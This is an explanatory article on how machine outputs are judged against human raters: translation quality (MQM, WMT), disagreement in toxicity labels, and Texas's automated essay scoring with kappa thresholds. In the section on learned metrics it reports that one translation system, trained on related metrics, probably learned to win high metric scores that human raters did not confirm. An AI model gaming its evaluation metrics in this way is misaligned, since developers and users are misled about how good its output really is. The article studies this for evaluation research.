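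The weights are partly a matter of convenience. The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking of systems and clear differences between them. They did not try to measure how much harm a mistranslation does compared with a clumsy phrase. The exact weight hardly mattered in their data, since counting only the major errors gave almost the same ranking.

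### Professionals and crowdworkers

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-rate translations from WMT's 2020 competition. They took ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs, some produced by people and the rest by machines. Three professional translators rated each segment, with the whole document in view. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the method, the researchers also had crowdworkers and a different group of professionals rate the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

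| | Place in the original WMT results | Crowdworkers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1st of 10 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4th | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10th | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine by MQM | 3rd | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
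| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Best machine by MQM | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers, who used the same scale as one of those groups, saw little difference between them. Their averages for the ten German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages on that scale ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. Each segment got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd, which may explain part of the contrast. Having fewer ratings would make the crowd's averages noisier, but it wouldn't push them closer together.

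The clearest example of the problem is the paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could while keeping its meaning. It came last in the original WMT results, but the professionals ranked it above all the machine translations. The original raters for this language pair were a mix of researchers and translators, so including some professionals was not enough. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowdworkers didn't see the Chinese and compared each output with a human reference, which could lead them to penalise good translations for differing from the reference, as BLEU can. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also found that crowdworkers mark down human translations that differ from the reference and favour literal machine output.

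The better German human translation had about one major error in every 23 segments, and the best machine translation had about one in every five. The Chinese human translations had roughly one in every two segments, even though professionals produced them. Any metric that uses such a translation as its reference will reward some of those errors.

MQM raters differ too. For Chinese to English, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 points and the most lenient 3.50, a bigger gap than that between people and machines. This difference did not distort the comparison, because each rater scored all ten versions of the same documents. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM raters of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English, which is better than for the simple scales. The method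 is labour-intensive, however. Freitag's team estimated that a ranking close to the one from their full data would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

### Results since large language models

Four years later, machine translations often ranked above human ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on 16 language pairs, using whole documents, deliberately difficult texts and material originally written in the source language. For most pairs, raters marked errors as major or minor and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs. Human translations, available for 15 pairs, were in the top group for only six. A year earlier, human translations were in the top group for seven of 11 pairs, according to *Findings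 of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), though the languages and texts were different.

The results vary a great deal by language. The human translation scored 87.5 to Gemini's 77.6 for English to Icelandic, but 70.5 to Gemini's 83.4 for English to Russian. Different agencies supplied the human translations. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these don't get the editing that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would, so a system that scores better than the human reference has done better than one agency's ordinary work.

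It may also matter who rated the translations. Professional translators, or for two pairs a mix of translators and linguists, rated six of the 15 language pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in five of them. A paid online crowd or a university's group of linguists, researchers and students rated the other nine, and the human translation reached the top group in one. This fits what happened in 2018 and 2021, but it isn't a controlled comparison, since the professionals' pairs included Icelandic and Estonian, for which machines have less text to learn from.

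Raters' agreement also varied widely. The correlation between raters' scores on a shared set of segments was 0.23 for English to Chinese, where the human translation finished behind ten systems, and 0.28 for English to Japanese, where it came first. Random disagreement mostly averages out over the nearly 400 ratings that each system received, but a shared preference for literal wording would not average out. High agreement isn't always reassuring. It reached 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, probably because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead, which raters could easily notice and scored close to zero.

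A machine translation researcher with experience as a translator checked the official ratings for Serbian. Some raters had left non-existent words unmarked or marked correct passages as wrong. Others had penalised whole segments for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, giving them scores from 10 to 90. The researcher then re-rated nine translations of 40 documents. Gemini still scored clearly higher than the human translation. The human translation had scored below the next two systems in the official ratings, but now scored about the same as them.

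The same researcher also marked unusually natural and idiomatic passages, which error counts ignore. These made up 4.2% of the words in the human translation, about 3.5% in Gemini's, and 5.7% in the one by GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical errors. This was one person's judgement on a small sample, but it suggests that a translation with few errors may not be the one a reader would enjoy most. That may be why fiction got the highest scores of any kind of text.

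WMT changed its method again in 2026, and raters now judge several translations of a passage together, as *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations that year are machine output that people have edited or that software has selected and checked. Comparisons with such references can't show whether machines translate better than a person working from scratch.

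### Learned metrics

Newer metrics use neural networks trained to predict human ratings, or language models as judges, instead of counting the words a translation shares with a reference. Many work without a reference translation, so they are less likely to penalize a good translation for unexpected wording.

By 2020 the better automatic metrics were already more useful than crowdworkers for comparing machine systems. Freitag and colleagues found that almost every metric agreed with the MQM ranking more closely than WMT's own human ratings did. On average, the metrics ordered pairs of machine systems the same way as MQM about 82% of the time for English to German and 72% for Chinese to English. When the researchers added human translations to the comparison, these figures fell to about 56% and 58%, little better than chance, so the metrics were nearly useless for testing human parity.

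The 2025 competition exposed a different weakness. A combination of metrics and model judges ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first for every human-rated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters put it in the top group for only three of the 16 pairs, and gave it 3.2 points out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic. It was still a good system for many languages, and came second for Czech and Russian. Its developers had used closely related metrics as the training signal, so it had probably learned to get high scores from them as well as to translate.

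Metrics also disagree with one another about individual passages. For each paragraph, Kocmi and colleagues used each of five metrics to sort the systems' translations into tenths, from worst to best. For 24% of the translations, two metrics gave placements at least six tenths apart. A low score from one metric is therefore weak grounds for rejecting the translation of a particular paragraph, though an average over a whole test set can still be informative.

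### Good enough for what

Standards for commercial translation mostly define quality by purpose. ISO 18587, the international standard for editing machine output, distinguishes light editing, which aims only for a text people can understand, from full editing, which aims for one comparable to a human translation. It sets no maximum number of errors. The American Translators Association has used a numerical limit in its certification exam, where 18 or more error points on a passage of about 250 words means failure. Both the ISO levels and the exam limit rest on professional judgement about what readers need, not on measurements of how often errors mislead people.

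MQM can at least make the choice explicit, because a buyer can change the weights. Suppose one translation of a repair manual has 10 major and 20 minor errors, and another has 2 major and 70 minor. If a major error adds 5 penalty points and a minor error adds 1, the first translation is better, with 70 points to the second's 80. If a major error adds 10 points, as the MQM standard recommends, the second is better, with 90 points to the first's 120. The two tie when a major error counts as much as 6.25 minor ones. A mechanic using the manual unedited should probably want the second. A publisher whose editors will correct every error might prefer the first, which needs 30 corrections instead of 72.

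The severity of an error also depends on how the translation will be used. A wrong number is embarrassing in a football report but could kill someone in a dosage instruction. Many versions of MQM have a "critical" category above "major", but Freitag's team left it out because its definition depends on context.

An average also gives little information about the worst pages. In the 2021 study, machines came close to human quality on some German documents and fell far short on others, and all the systems tended to do badly on the same documents. In 2025, at least one system produced a nearly perfect translation for most segments, but even the best system for a language often scored below 90 on individual segments. If the text matters, someone who reads both languages still has to find the bad passages.

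Winning a comparison does not make a translation usable. In 2025, Gemini ranked first for English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, with a score of 9.8 out of 100. The human translation scored 9.6. Systems often answered in Swahili instead of Maasai, and the four raters barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17).

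## Rating toxic comments, where people disagree

A reader who dislikes a translation can usually point to an error in it, but often the only evidence that a comment is toxic is how readers react, and their reactions differ. Websites use classifiers to find toxic comments and hide or remove them. Although readers disagree, the developers of these classifiers usually give each comment a single reference label.

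Jigsaw, a unit of Google, published a widely used collection of 1.8 million comments. Between four and ten people rated each comment as toxic or not, with more raters for the comments that were hardest to settle. Developers normally take the majority's answer as the label, so a comment that six of ten raters found toxic gets the same label as one that all ten found toxic.

Combining answers can produce a label that most raters did not choose. Kucharski describes an example in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* It comes from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions from a list of 28. The comment read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One rater chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, a third admiration, a fourth gratitude, and a fifth approval and desire. GoEmotions kept any emotion that at least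 two raters had chosen, so the comment's label is approval, which three of the five had not chosen.

A language model trained on the GoEmotions labels reached an F1 score of only 0.46, yet it matched the labels better than 87% of the raters did. Kucharski attributes this to the model having learned, at best, the rule for combining raters' answers rather than how people read emotions. The model did poorly on other collections of emotional text until it had trained on many labels from each.

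### Scoring a classifier against individuals

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed measuring how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions. They compare each decision with every rater's stable opinion instead of the majority's label. A rater's stable opinion is the answer they would give most often if they could rate the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. A single label may not match this opinion, because raters make slips and some answer differently when they see the same comment again.

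The method has four steps, shown here for a comment that six raters called toxic and four did not.

1. Measure how often raters contradict themselves. Jigsaw's data include about 100,000 repeat labels, where a rater saw the same comment again. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, the two answers differed 29% of the time.
2. Convert this into a slip rate *s*, the chance that a label differs from the rater's stable opinion. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which has probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). This equals 29% when *s* is about 17.6%.
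3. Correct the votes, using stable share = (observed share − *s*) / (1 − 2*s*). For the "toxic" votes this gives (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%. More raters hold the majority view, so more slips go from the majority to the minority than the other way, and the raw votes exaggerate the disagreement.
4. Draw ten labels at random from the corrected shares, here 65% toxic and 35% not, and score the classifier's one decision against all ten.

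The main results use AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one. The best published system for Jigsaw's data had an AUC of 0.95 against the majority labels. Gordon and colleagues report a corrected AUC of 0.73, but for a hypothetical system that always gives the majority's answer and would score a perfect 1 on the usual test. They also tested a real classifier, whose AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73 after the correction.

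The imaginary system's recall was only 49%, meaning that about half of all stable "toxic" opinions were about comments that most raters considered acceptable. A system that makes one decision per comment can't agree with both the majority and the raters who found those comments toxic.

The lower score doesn't mean that the classifier predicts the majority's view less well than its developers thought. It also doesn't mean that people reject 27% of its decisions, because AUC is not a share of decisions. Gordon and colleagues treat 0.73 as the highest score any classifier could reach, but this isn't quite right for AUC, which measures ranking. A system that answers only yes or no can't rank a comment that every rater finds toxic above one that raters disagree about. Suppose that 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of raters find four comments toxic. Giving the majority's answer on each comment produces an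 AUC of 0.80, while scoring each by its share of "toxic" votes produces 0.90.

The figure also depends on the estimated slip rate. With no correction for slips, the imaginary system's AUC is 0.70. With a different estimate of the slip rate, based on the answers of similar raters, it is 0.81. Gordon and colleagues checked the correction on 577 comments that some raters had labelled at least three times. The correction closed about 36% of the gap between the uncorrected AUC and the AUC against each rater's most frequent answer, so much of the distortion from slips probably remains.

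Rating toxicity differs clearly from tasks where the right answer is more obvious. Always giving the majority's answer would match 91% of individual opinions on small photographs of common objects and 63% on the credibility of news articles.

### Two comments with the same label

Suppose five raters vote 5 to 0 that one comment is toxic and 3 to 2 that another is. Both get the label "toxic". Three systems each predict the share of people who would find each comment toxic, and the evaluator counts any prediction above 50% as "toxic".

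| | First comment | Second comment | Accuracy against the majority | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 100% | 60% | | |
| System A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| System B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| System C | 100% | 40% | 50% | 0.10 |

The distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. With two labels, it is the gap between the predicted and actual share of "toxic" votes. A and B have the same accuracy, and C has the lowest, although C's prediction for the second comment is closer to the raters' votes than A's is.

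A distance suits a website that wants to treat disputed comments differently, for instance by sending them to a moderator. But five votes are a poor measure of what people in general think. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, the 95% interval for the share of all such raters who would agree is about 15% to 95%. With 60 of 100 raters, it is about 50% to 70%. Most projects can't afford 100 raters per comment unless they test far fewer comments.

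### More comments or more raters

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how to divide a fixed labelling budget. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) summarises them. The data included 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people rated for toxicity, 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. A fourth collection had 2,000 tweets about jobs, with five raters each.

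None of these collections had enough raters on enough items to test every possible split, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the votes in each one and used it to simulate human raters and two AI systems. System A's answers followed the same pattern as people's, and system B's had some error added, so a good test should show that A is better. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with between one and 500 raters per item, and looked for the smallest budget at which the difference was statistically significant.

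| Collection | Labels needed for accuracy (raters per item) | Labels needed for distance (raters per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive items, 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Accuracy uses only the most common answer on each comment. Once that answer is fairly clear, a vote on a new comment is more useful than another vote on the same one, because it adds another test. In the simulation, extra votes also helped the worse system catch up, because its random errors were more often in the minority. Distance uses the share of votes on each comment, which only more raters can measure precisely. The last row is an exception for accuracy, probably because a single rater choosing among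 12 answers often doesn't pick the most common one.

The usual three to ten raters can be a poor compromise. In one set of simulated tests on toxic comments, each with 2,500 labels, system A had the better accuracy in 86% of tests with one rater per comment, 65% with ten and 41% with 100. With 100 raters, each test covers only 25 comments, so many of the tests A didn't win were probably ties. Measured by distance, A did better in 86% of tests with one rater, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. The two measures are the same with one rater because each answer either matches the single vote or doesn't.

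With 120 raters per comment, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only about eight comments. That was enough in the simulation because system B's errors were random. A real classifier might handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments could easily include no sarcasm. Pandita and colleagues did not try other kinds of error, and they could not afford to check the results by collecting new labels. Their recommendation of more than ten raters per item is better supported than the specific figures in the table.

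The simulation also treated every label as independent, but one person rates many comments, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real labels. In the toxicity collection, each group of raters had labelled a batch of 20 comments. When the researchers kept these batches together, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 with accuracy as the metric, and from 500 to 1,000 with a measure of distance.

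The newer study only partly confirms the advice to use few raters for accuracy. One rater per comment was still best for the toxicity collection, but accuracy required 5,000 labels with 40 raters per conversation for the chatbot data, and 10,000 labels with 100 raters per item for the offensive items. Distance required only 1,000 labels for each of these two datasets, again with many raters per item.

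### Whether other raters would give the same ranking

A developer choosing between systems also wants to know whether a different group of raters would have ranked the systems the same way. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) measures this by ranking the systems with all the raters, ranking them again with a random subset of raters, and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. The ranking's stability is the average correlation over many subsets, and a stability of 1 means the order never changes.

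Narrow majorities make rankings less stable. If three raters say "toxic" and two say "not toxic", a random three of the five will have the opposite majority 30% of the time. A 5 to 0 majority can't flip this way. STABLEVAL reduces this instability by giving partial credit. It estimates each rater's error rates, much as Dawid and Skene did, and uses them to calculate a probability for each possible label. A system's score then depends on all of these probabilities, not just the most likely label.

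STABLEVAL gave the most stable rankings on MT-Bench, a test in which people compared answers from six chatbots and were unanimous only 17% of the time. Every method had perfect stability on a collection of abusive conversations with chatbots, where raters were unanimous 78% of the time, and on a test of factual accuracy in summaries. These ties are weak evidence because both tests compared only two systems. On a small set of medical summaries, STABLEVAL was slightly less stable than a majority vote.

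A stable ranking is useful but can still be wrong. STABLEVAL assumes that each item has a correct label, which raters perceive with varying reliability. If a rater often disagrees with the others about toxicity because of a different background, the method may treat the disagreement as unreliability and give that rater's votes less weight. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that the method could obscure genuine minority views.

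### Opinion or carelessness

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that developers should stop treating all differences between raters as a defect. Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences, which can arise because the text is ambiguous, raters hold different views or several answers are correct. The term excludes errors caused by inattention. Plank considers the word "disagreement" misleading because it implies that the different answers can't all be right. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had made a similar case in 2015, describing raters' answers as a range of reasonable interpretations.

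The opposing view is that disagreement comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, so better training and clearer rules would remove most of it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, think this depends on the task. If people count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is a mistake. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they must draw on their own experience and beliefs, and some disagreement will remain however careful they are. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and examining each disagreement to see whether clearer instructions would settle it.

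Stricter rules can also raise agreement by changing what raters are judging. Kraus and Kroll describe a project that classified television programmes by how violent they were and gave raters detailed rules so that they would agree. They did, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Repeat labels give some evidence of how much disagreement comes from carelessness. In Jigsaw's data, 29% of the labels on comments that the majority called toxic were "not toxic". The share fell to 23% after Gordon and colleagues removed the estimated slips, so inconsistency explains only about a fifth of the dissent on these comments. They also cite a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, though a better definition might have helped more.

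Asking raters twice can't detect a lasting misunderstanding. A rater who believes that all swearing is toxic, when the instructions allow friendly swearing, will give the same wrong answer both times. Written reasons can reveal this, and Plank has asked raters for them in other labelling work. Someone still has to decide which reasons are acceptable. When lawyers disagreed about relevance, a senior lawyer could usually settle it by checking the document against the request. Toxicity raters often have no such standard.

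### Whose judgement counts

If the remaining differences are opinions, the labels depend partly on who the raters are. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) surveyed the 17,280 people whose ratings Google later used in its simulations. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

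A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose a comment targets a group, and 80% of that group find it toxic but only 30% of everyone else do. If the group makes up a tenth of the raters, 35% of all raters find the comment toxic and the label is "not toxic". If the group makes up half of the raters, 55% do and the label is "toxic", even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake. Scoring against individual raters doesn't solve this, because each rater still counts equally. Gordon and colleagues point out that the easiest way to improve a classifier's score is to match the judgements of the largest group.

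In a later project called jury learning, Gordon and colleagues built a classifier that predicts how different raters would respond to a comment. A moderator chooses which kinds of people make up the "jury", and their predicted answers determine the classifier's decision. According to Stanford HAI, an AI institute, moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the original pool of raters, and this changed 14% of decisions about toxicity. The choice of jury therefore affects the decisions, but this result doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

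A website must also choose what share of readers must object before it removes a comment. It can use the same rule as for referring patients to an eye specialist, with the share of readers who object in place of the probability of disease. If leaving a comment up harms each objector twice as much as removing it harms each other reader, removal does less harm once more than a third of readers object. The website would then remove the comment in the example even if it relied on the original raters, since 35% of them objected. Deciding by majority vote in effect treats the two harms as equal.

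A system could also use different toxicity thresholds for different readers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that only half of participants agreed with Jigsaw's Perspective classifier about comments it scored as 90% likely to be toxic. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting one for each person improved it by 86%. Some of the larger gain may come from fitting thresholds to chance patterns, since each person rated only about 20 comments. Still, the difference suggests that people within a group vary a lot, so one member's ratings can't represent the whole group. Personal thresholds work when a website hides comments from individual readers, but not when it deletes comments for everyone.

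## Scoring school essays by machine in Texas

A pupil's essay needs a single score, whereas a website can show a comment to some readers and hide it from others. As with comments, the only basis for the score is what readers think of the writing. States train raters to apply a written rubric and treat their scores as the reference. Texas now uses a machine to predict the raters' scores and has explicit rules for how close the predictions must be.

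Since 2023, Texas law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75% of the points on the state's tests, known as STAAR. According to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), pupils wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, and the state had 21 days to return the results. Scoring them all by hand would have cost an extra $15 million to $20 million. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The state uses the results to grade every school from A to F. If a school fails for five years, the state must close it or appoint managers to run the district.

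### How the machine and the raters divide the work

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 10. Each test had two short-answer questions and one essay. Two raters score each essay separately, each giving 0 to 3 points for its ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. Their points are added, for a maximum of 10. If their scores differ by more than one point on either scale, an expert's score is doubled and replaces both.

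The scoring engine, made by Cambium Assessment, measures features of a response's meaning and writing quality. For each essay scale, it has one model that imitates the first rater and another that imitates the second, and it combines their probabilities to find the most likely total. It scored all 9,690,388 responses, and people then rescored more than a quarter of them without seeing its scores. If a response had a human score, that score was final.

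| How the response got its final score | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 6,952,864 | 71.8% |
| People, because the engine had low confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| People, as a random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| People, because of unusual content or scores | 222,471 | 2.3% |

The engine refers doubtful responses to people, much as the tumour detector refers doubtful patches to a pathologist. A separate model predicts whether the engine's score will match the human one, and people score the tenth of responses least likely to match. The share referred reached 16% because the developers retrained the engine partway through, and each version flagged its own lowest tenth.

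The engine flags a response's content as unusual if too large a share of its words were absent from the training sample. The final version flagged about 65,000 such responses, and on every question raters gave at least 97% of them zero. The agency is therefore considering letting the machine score them alone, although a few hundred earned points. An essay also goes to an expert if the two models that score it disagree by more than a point, or if it is very short but scores above the minimum. Experts gave these essays scores across the whole range.

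Some responses get an automatic zero, and no person reads them. They include blank answers, essays of eight words or fewer, and essays with at least 80% of their text copied from the test. Under these rules, 10% of all essays and almost 16% of third-grade essays got zeros. Most of these essays probably deserved zero, but the agency's agreement figures leave them out, so the figures can't show how often the rules were wrong.

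### Retraining on the current year's answers

The engine was first trained on trial answers that pupils wrote in 2022 and 2023. Answers on the real tests might differ, and raters might apply the rubric differently in a new year. People began scoring the random sample while pupils took the tests, from 7 to 19 April. A few days after testing closed, the developers retrained the models on the human scores available by then and rescored every response with the engine.

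This is a good way to deal with distribution shift, but it complicates the evaluation. The developers held out 15% of the retraining data for testing, but most of the data they received were responses on which two raters had agreed, which are probably easier to score. The full random sample doesn't have this problem, but the engine had been trained on roughly a quarter of its short answers and an eighth of its essays. Both problems could make the engine look more accurate than it is. On short answers, it matched the human score on 87.8% of the held-out responses and 87.1% of the full sample. The agency published no figures for a random sample the engine had never seen.

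### The acceptance rules

The rules come mainly from a framework that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer published in 2012:

- The weighted kappa between machine and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference between machine and human scores should be no more than 0.15 in either direction.

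Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, but scoring an essay 5 instead of 6 is a much smaller error than scoring it 0. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual version, penalises the square of the difference:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference if scores were paired at random)

Suppose one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 1 and 3. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. Comparing each of the first rater's scores with each of the second's gives an average squared difference of 1.33. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.67/1.33, or 0.50.

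The standardised mean difference shows whether the machine scores higher or lower than people on average. It is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On one third-grade question, the machine averaged 0.91 and people averaged 0.81, with a standard deviation of about 0.76. The result, 0.13, was just within the limit.

Texas applied the 0.70 minimum to essays and the comparison with human raters to short answers. For short answers, it also adopted a rule from an earlier multi-state testing programme that exact agreement should be no more than 5.25 points below the human rate. It applied the limit on the mean difference to both essays and short answers.

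| | Random sample | Low-confidence responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Short answers (averages)** | | |
| Exact agreement, two raters | 84.8% | 78.9% |
| Exact agreement, machine and human | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Weighted kappa, two raters | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa, machine and human | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| **Essays (range over both scales and all grades)** | | |
| Exact agreement, machine and human | 49–61% | 27–50% |
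| Two or more points apart | 7–13% | 9–30% |
| Weighted kappa, machine and human | 0.81–0.92 | 0.38–0.76 |

All 24 questions passed on the random sample. When the agency split the results by sex, ethnicity, family income and knowledge of English, every essay question passed for every group, but one short-answer question failed for boys and for pupils still learning English.

On the low-confidence responses, ten of the 16 short-answer questions would have failed the exact-agreement rule, and 14 of the 16 essay scores (two for each grade) would have failed by falling below 0.70. A useful confidence measure should flag responses that the engine scores poorly, but people found these essays hard too. Before their points were added together, the two raters agreed exactly on about 55% of the low-confidence essay scores. The engine's two models matched the raters they imitated on 52% and 55%. Sending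 a doubtful essay to human raters therefore often gives the pupil a score that is not much more certain than the engine's.

### Criticism of the thresholds

The reason for choosing 0.70 is weak. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains that 0.70 corresponds to the machine accounting for about half of the variance in scores, since 0.70 squared is 0.49. That doesn't explain why half should be enough for a pupil or a school.

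Weighted kappa also depends on how widely the scores are spread. If both raters in the example had given the third essay 4 instead of 3, their disagreements would be the same, but kappa would rise from 0.50 to 0.79.

The way raters' scores are combined can determine whether a machine passes. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, tested a model that had a kappa of 0.66 when the reference was the average of two raters' scores and 0.74 when it was their sum, although the ratings were the same. Texas uses sums. For conventions in fourth-grade essays, the engine's two models had kappas of 0.67 and 0.73 with single raters, but their combined score had a kappa of 0.82 with the raters' total. Some of that increase is legitimate because summing lets some of the raters' errors cancel out, but summing also makes a fixed minimum of 0.70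 easier to reach.

Casabianca and colleagues examine an alternative measure that corrects for errors in the human ratings. The machine tries to predict the average score that many raters would give each response. The measure is the proportion by which its mean squared error is smaller than the error from giving every response the same average score, so a value of 1 means perfect prediction. They mention a question on which a machine had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no mean difference, but scored only 0.25 on this measure.

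They also tested how much bad scoring of one question would affect pupils. They added noise to the machine's scores on an English proficiency test until the weighted kappa for that question fell from 0.90 to 0.57. On the full test, where the question carried about 5% of the points, the share of pupils placed at the same level as with human scoring fell only from 99.3% to 96.8%. On a shorter version, where it carried about 9%, the share fell from 98.8% to 90.0%. An acceptable kappa therefore depends on how much the question counts, and a single threshold does not account for this.

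### Why human agreement is not the upper limit

On essays, as with yes-or-no labels, a machine can achieve higher agreement than two raters reach with each other. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives two ceilings to use instead of rater agreement. It defines an essay's true score as the average that all suitable raters would give it, and treats each rater's score as that true score plus an independent error.

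Suppose true scores have a variance of 3 and each rater's errors have a variance of 1.

1. Two raters share only the true score, so their scores correlate at 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75.
2. Averaging their scores halves the error variance to 0.5. The reliability of the average, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true scores, is 3/3.5, or 0.857.
3. A perfect scorer would always give the true score. Its correlation with the average is the square root of 0.857, or 0.926.
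4. A human-like scorer makes errors as large as one rater's. Its correlation with the average is the square root of 0.75 × 0.857, or about 0.80.

Weighted kappa is nearly equal to the correlation when two sets of scores have the same mean and spread, so the same ceilings apply to kappa. Two raters reach only 0.75 with each other because each score contains one rater's full error. The average of their scores contains less error, so a machine that reaches 0.80 against the average looks better than the raters but is only as accurate as one of them.

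Uto tested the theory on simulated scores with known true values. Even when the noise was so large that the kappa between two raters was 0.48, the predicted ceiling for a perfect scorer was 0.81 and the actual figure was 0.80.

Uto then calculated the ceilings for two public collections. ASAP has eight sets of English essays, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored separately for six qualities such as grammar and vocabulary. The first machine result for each collection comes from a standard language model that Uto trained. The second comes from a stronger published system with a slightly different test set-up. The last two rows apply the same formulas to the average results for the Texas essays.

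| | Two raters | Human-like scorer | Perfect scorer | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| Texas, ideas | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Texas, conventions | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

On these figures, the Texas engine predicts the raters' total better than another single rater would, though not perfectly. The comparison is rough because some of the essays were in the engine's training data. Experts also settled large disagreements between raters, which made the reference more reliable than the formulas assume, so the ceilings should be somewhat higher.

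The ceilings also show that inconsistent raters can make either acceptance rule give the wrong result. On ELLIPSE, a scorer as good as a human rater would reach 0.58 and fail the fixed minimum of 0.70. A poor machine with a kappa of 0.40 would pass the relative rule, because it would be no more than 0.10 below the raters' 0.50.

The argument depends on raters making independent errors. Suppose that true scores have a variance of 2, that all raters share a bias, such as a liking for long essays, which adds a variance of 1, and that each rater's own errors add another 1. Two raters still correlate at 0.75, so the formula still gives 0.926 for a perfect scorer. But a machine that ignored length and gave the true score would reach only 0.76, while one that had learned the bias would reach 0.926. Uto acknowledges that shared bias can make the real ceiling lower than the calculated one.

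If a true score is defined as the average score from all suitable raters, it includes any bias they all share. The machine can still be an excellent substitute for the raters, but its agreement with them can't show whether the machine or the raters reward good writing.

### What the Dallas appeals can show

Complaints began in December 2023, when the engine was first used on a limited scale and more written answers got zero. The agency told The Texas Tribune that a new rubric allowed zeros for poor answers as well as blank ones, and that many December candidates were retaking the test after a low score. The spring 2024 figures partly support the agency. On the random sample, the engine gave essays zero about as often as people did, or less often. For ideas in fifth-grade essays, people gave zero to 47% and the engine to 38%. These figures again leave out the automatic zeros.

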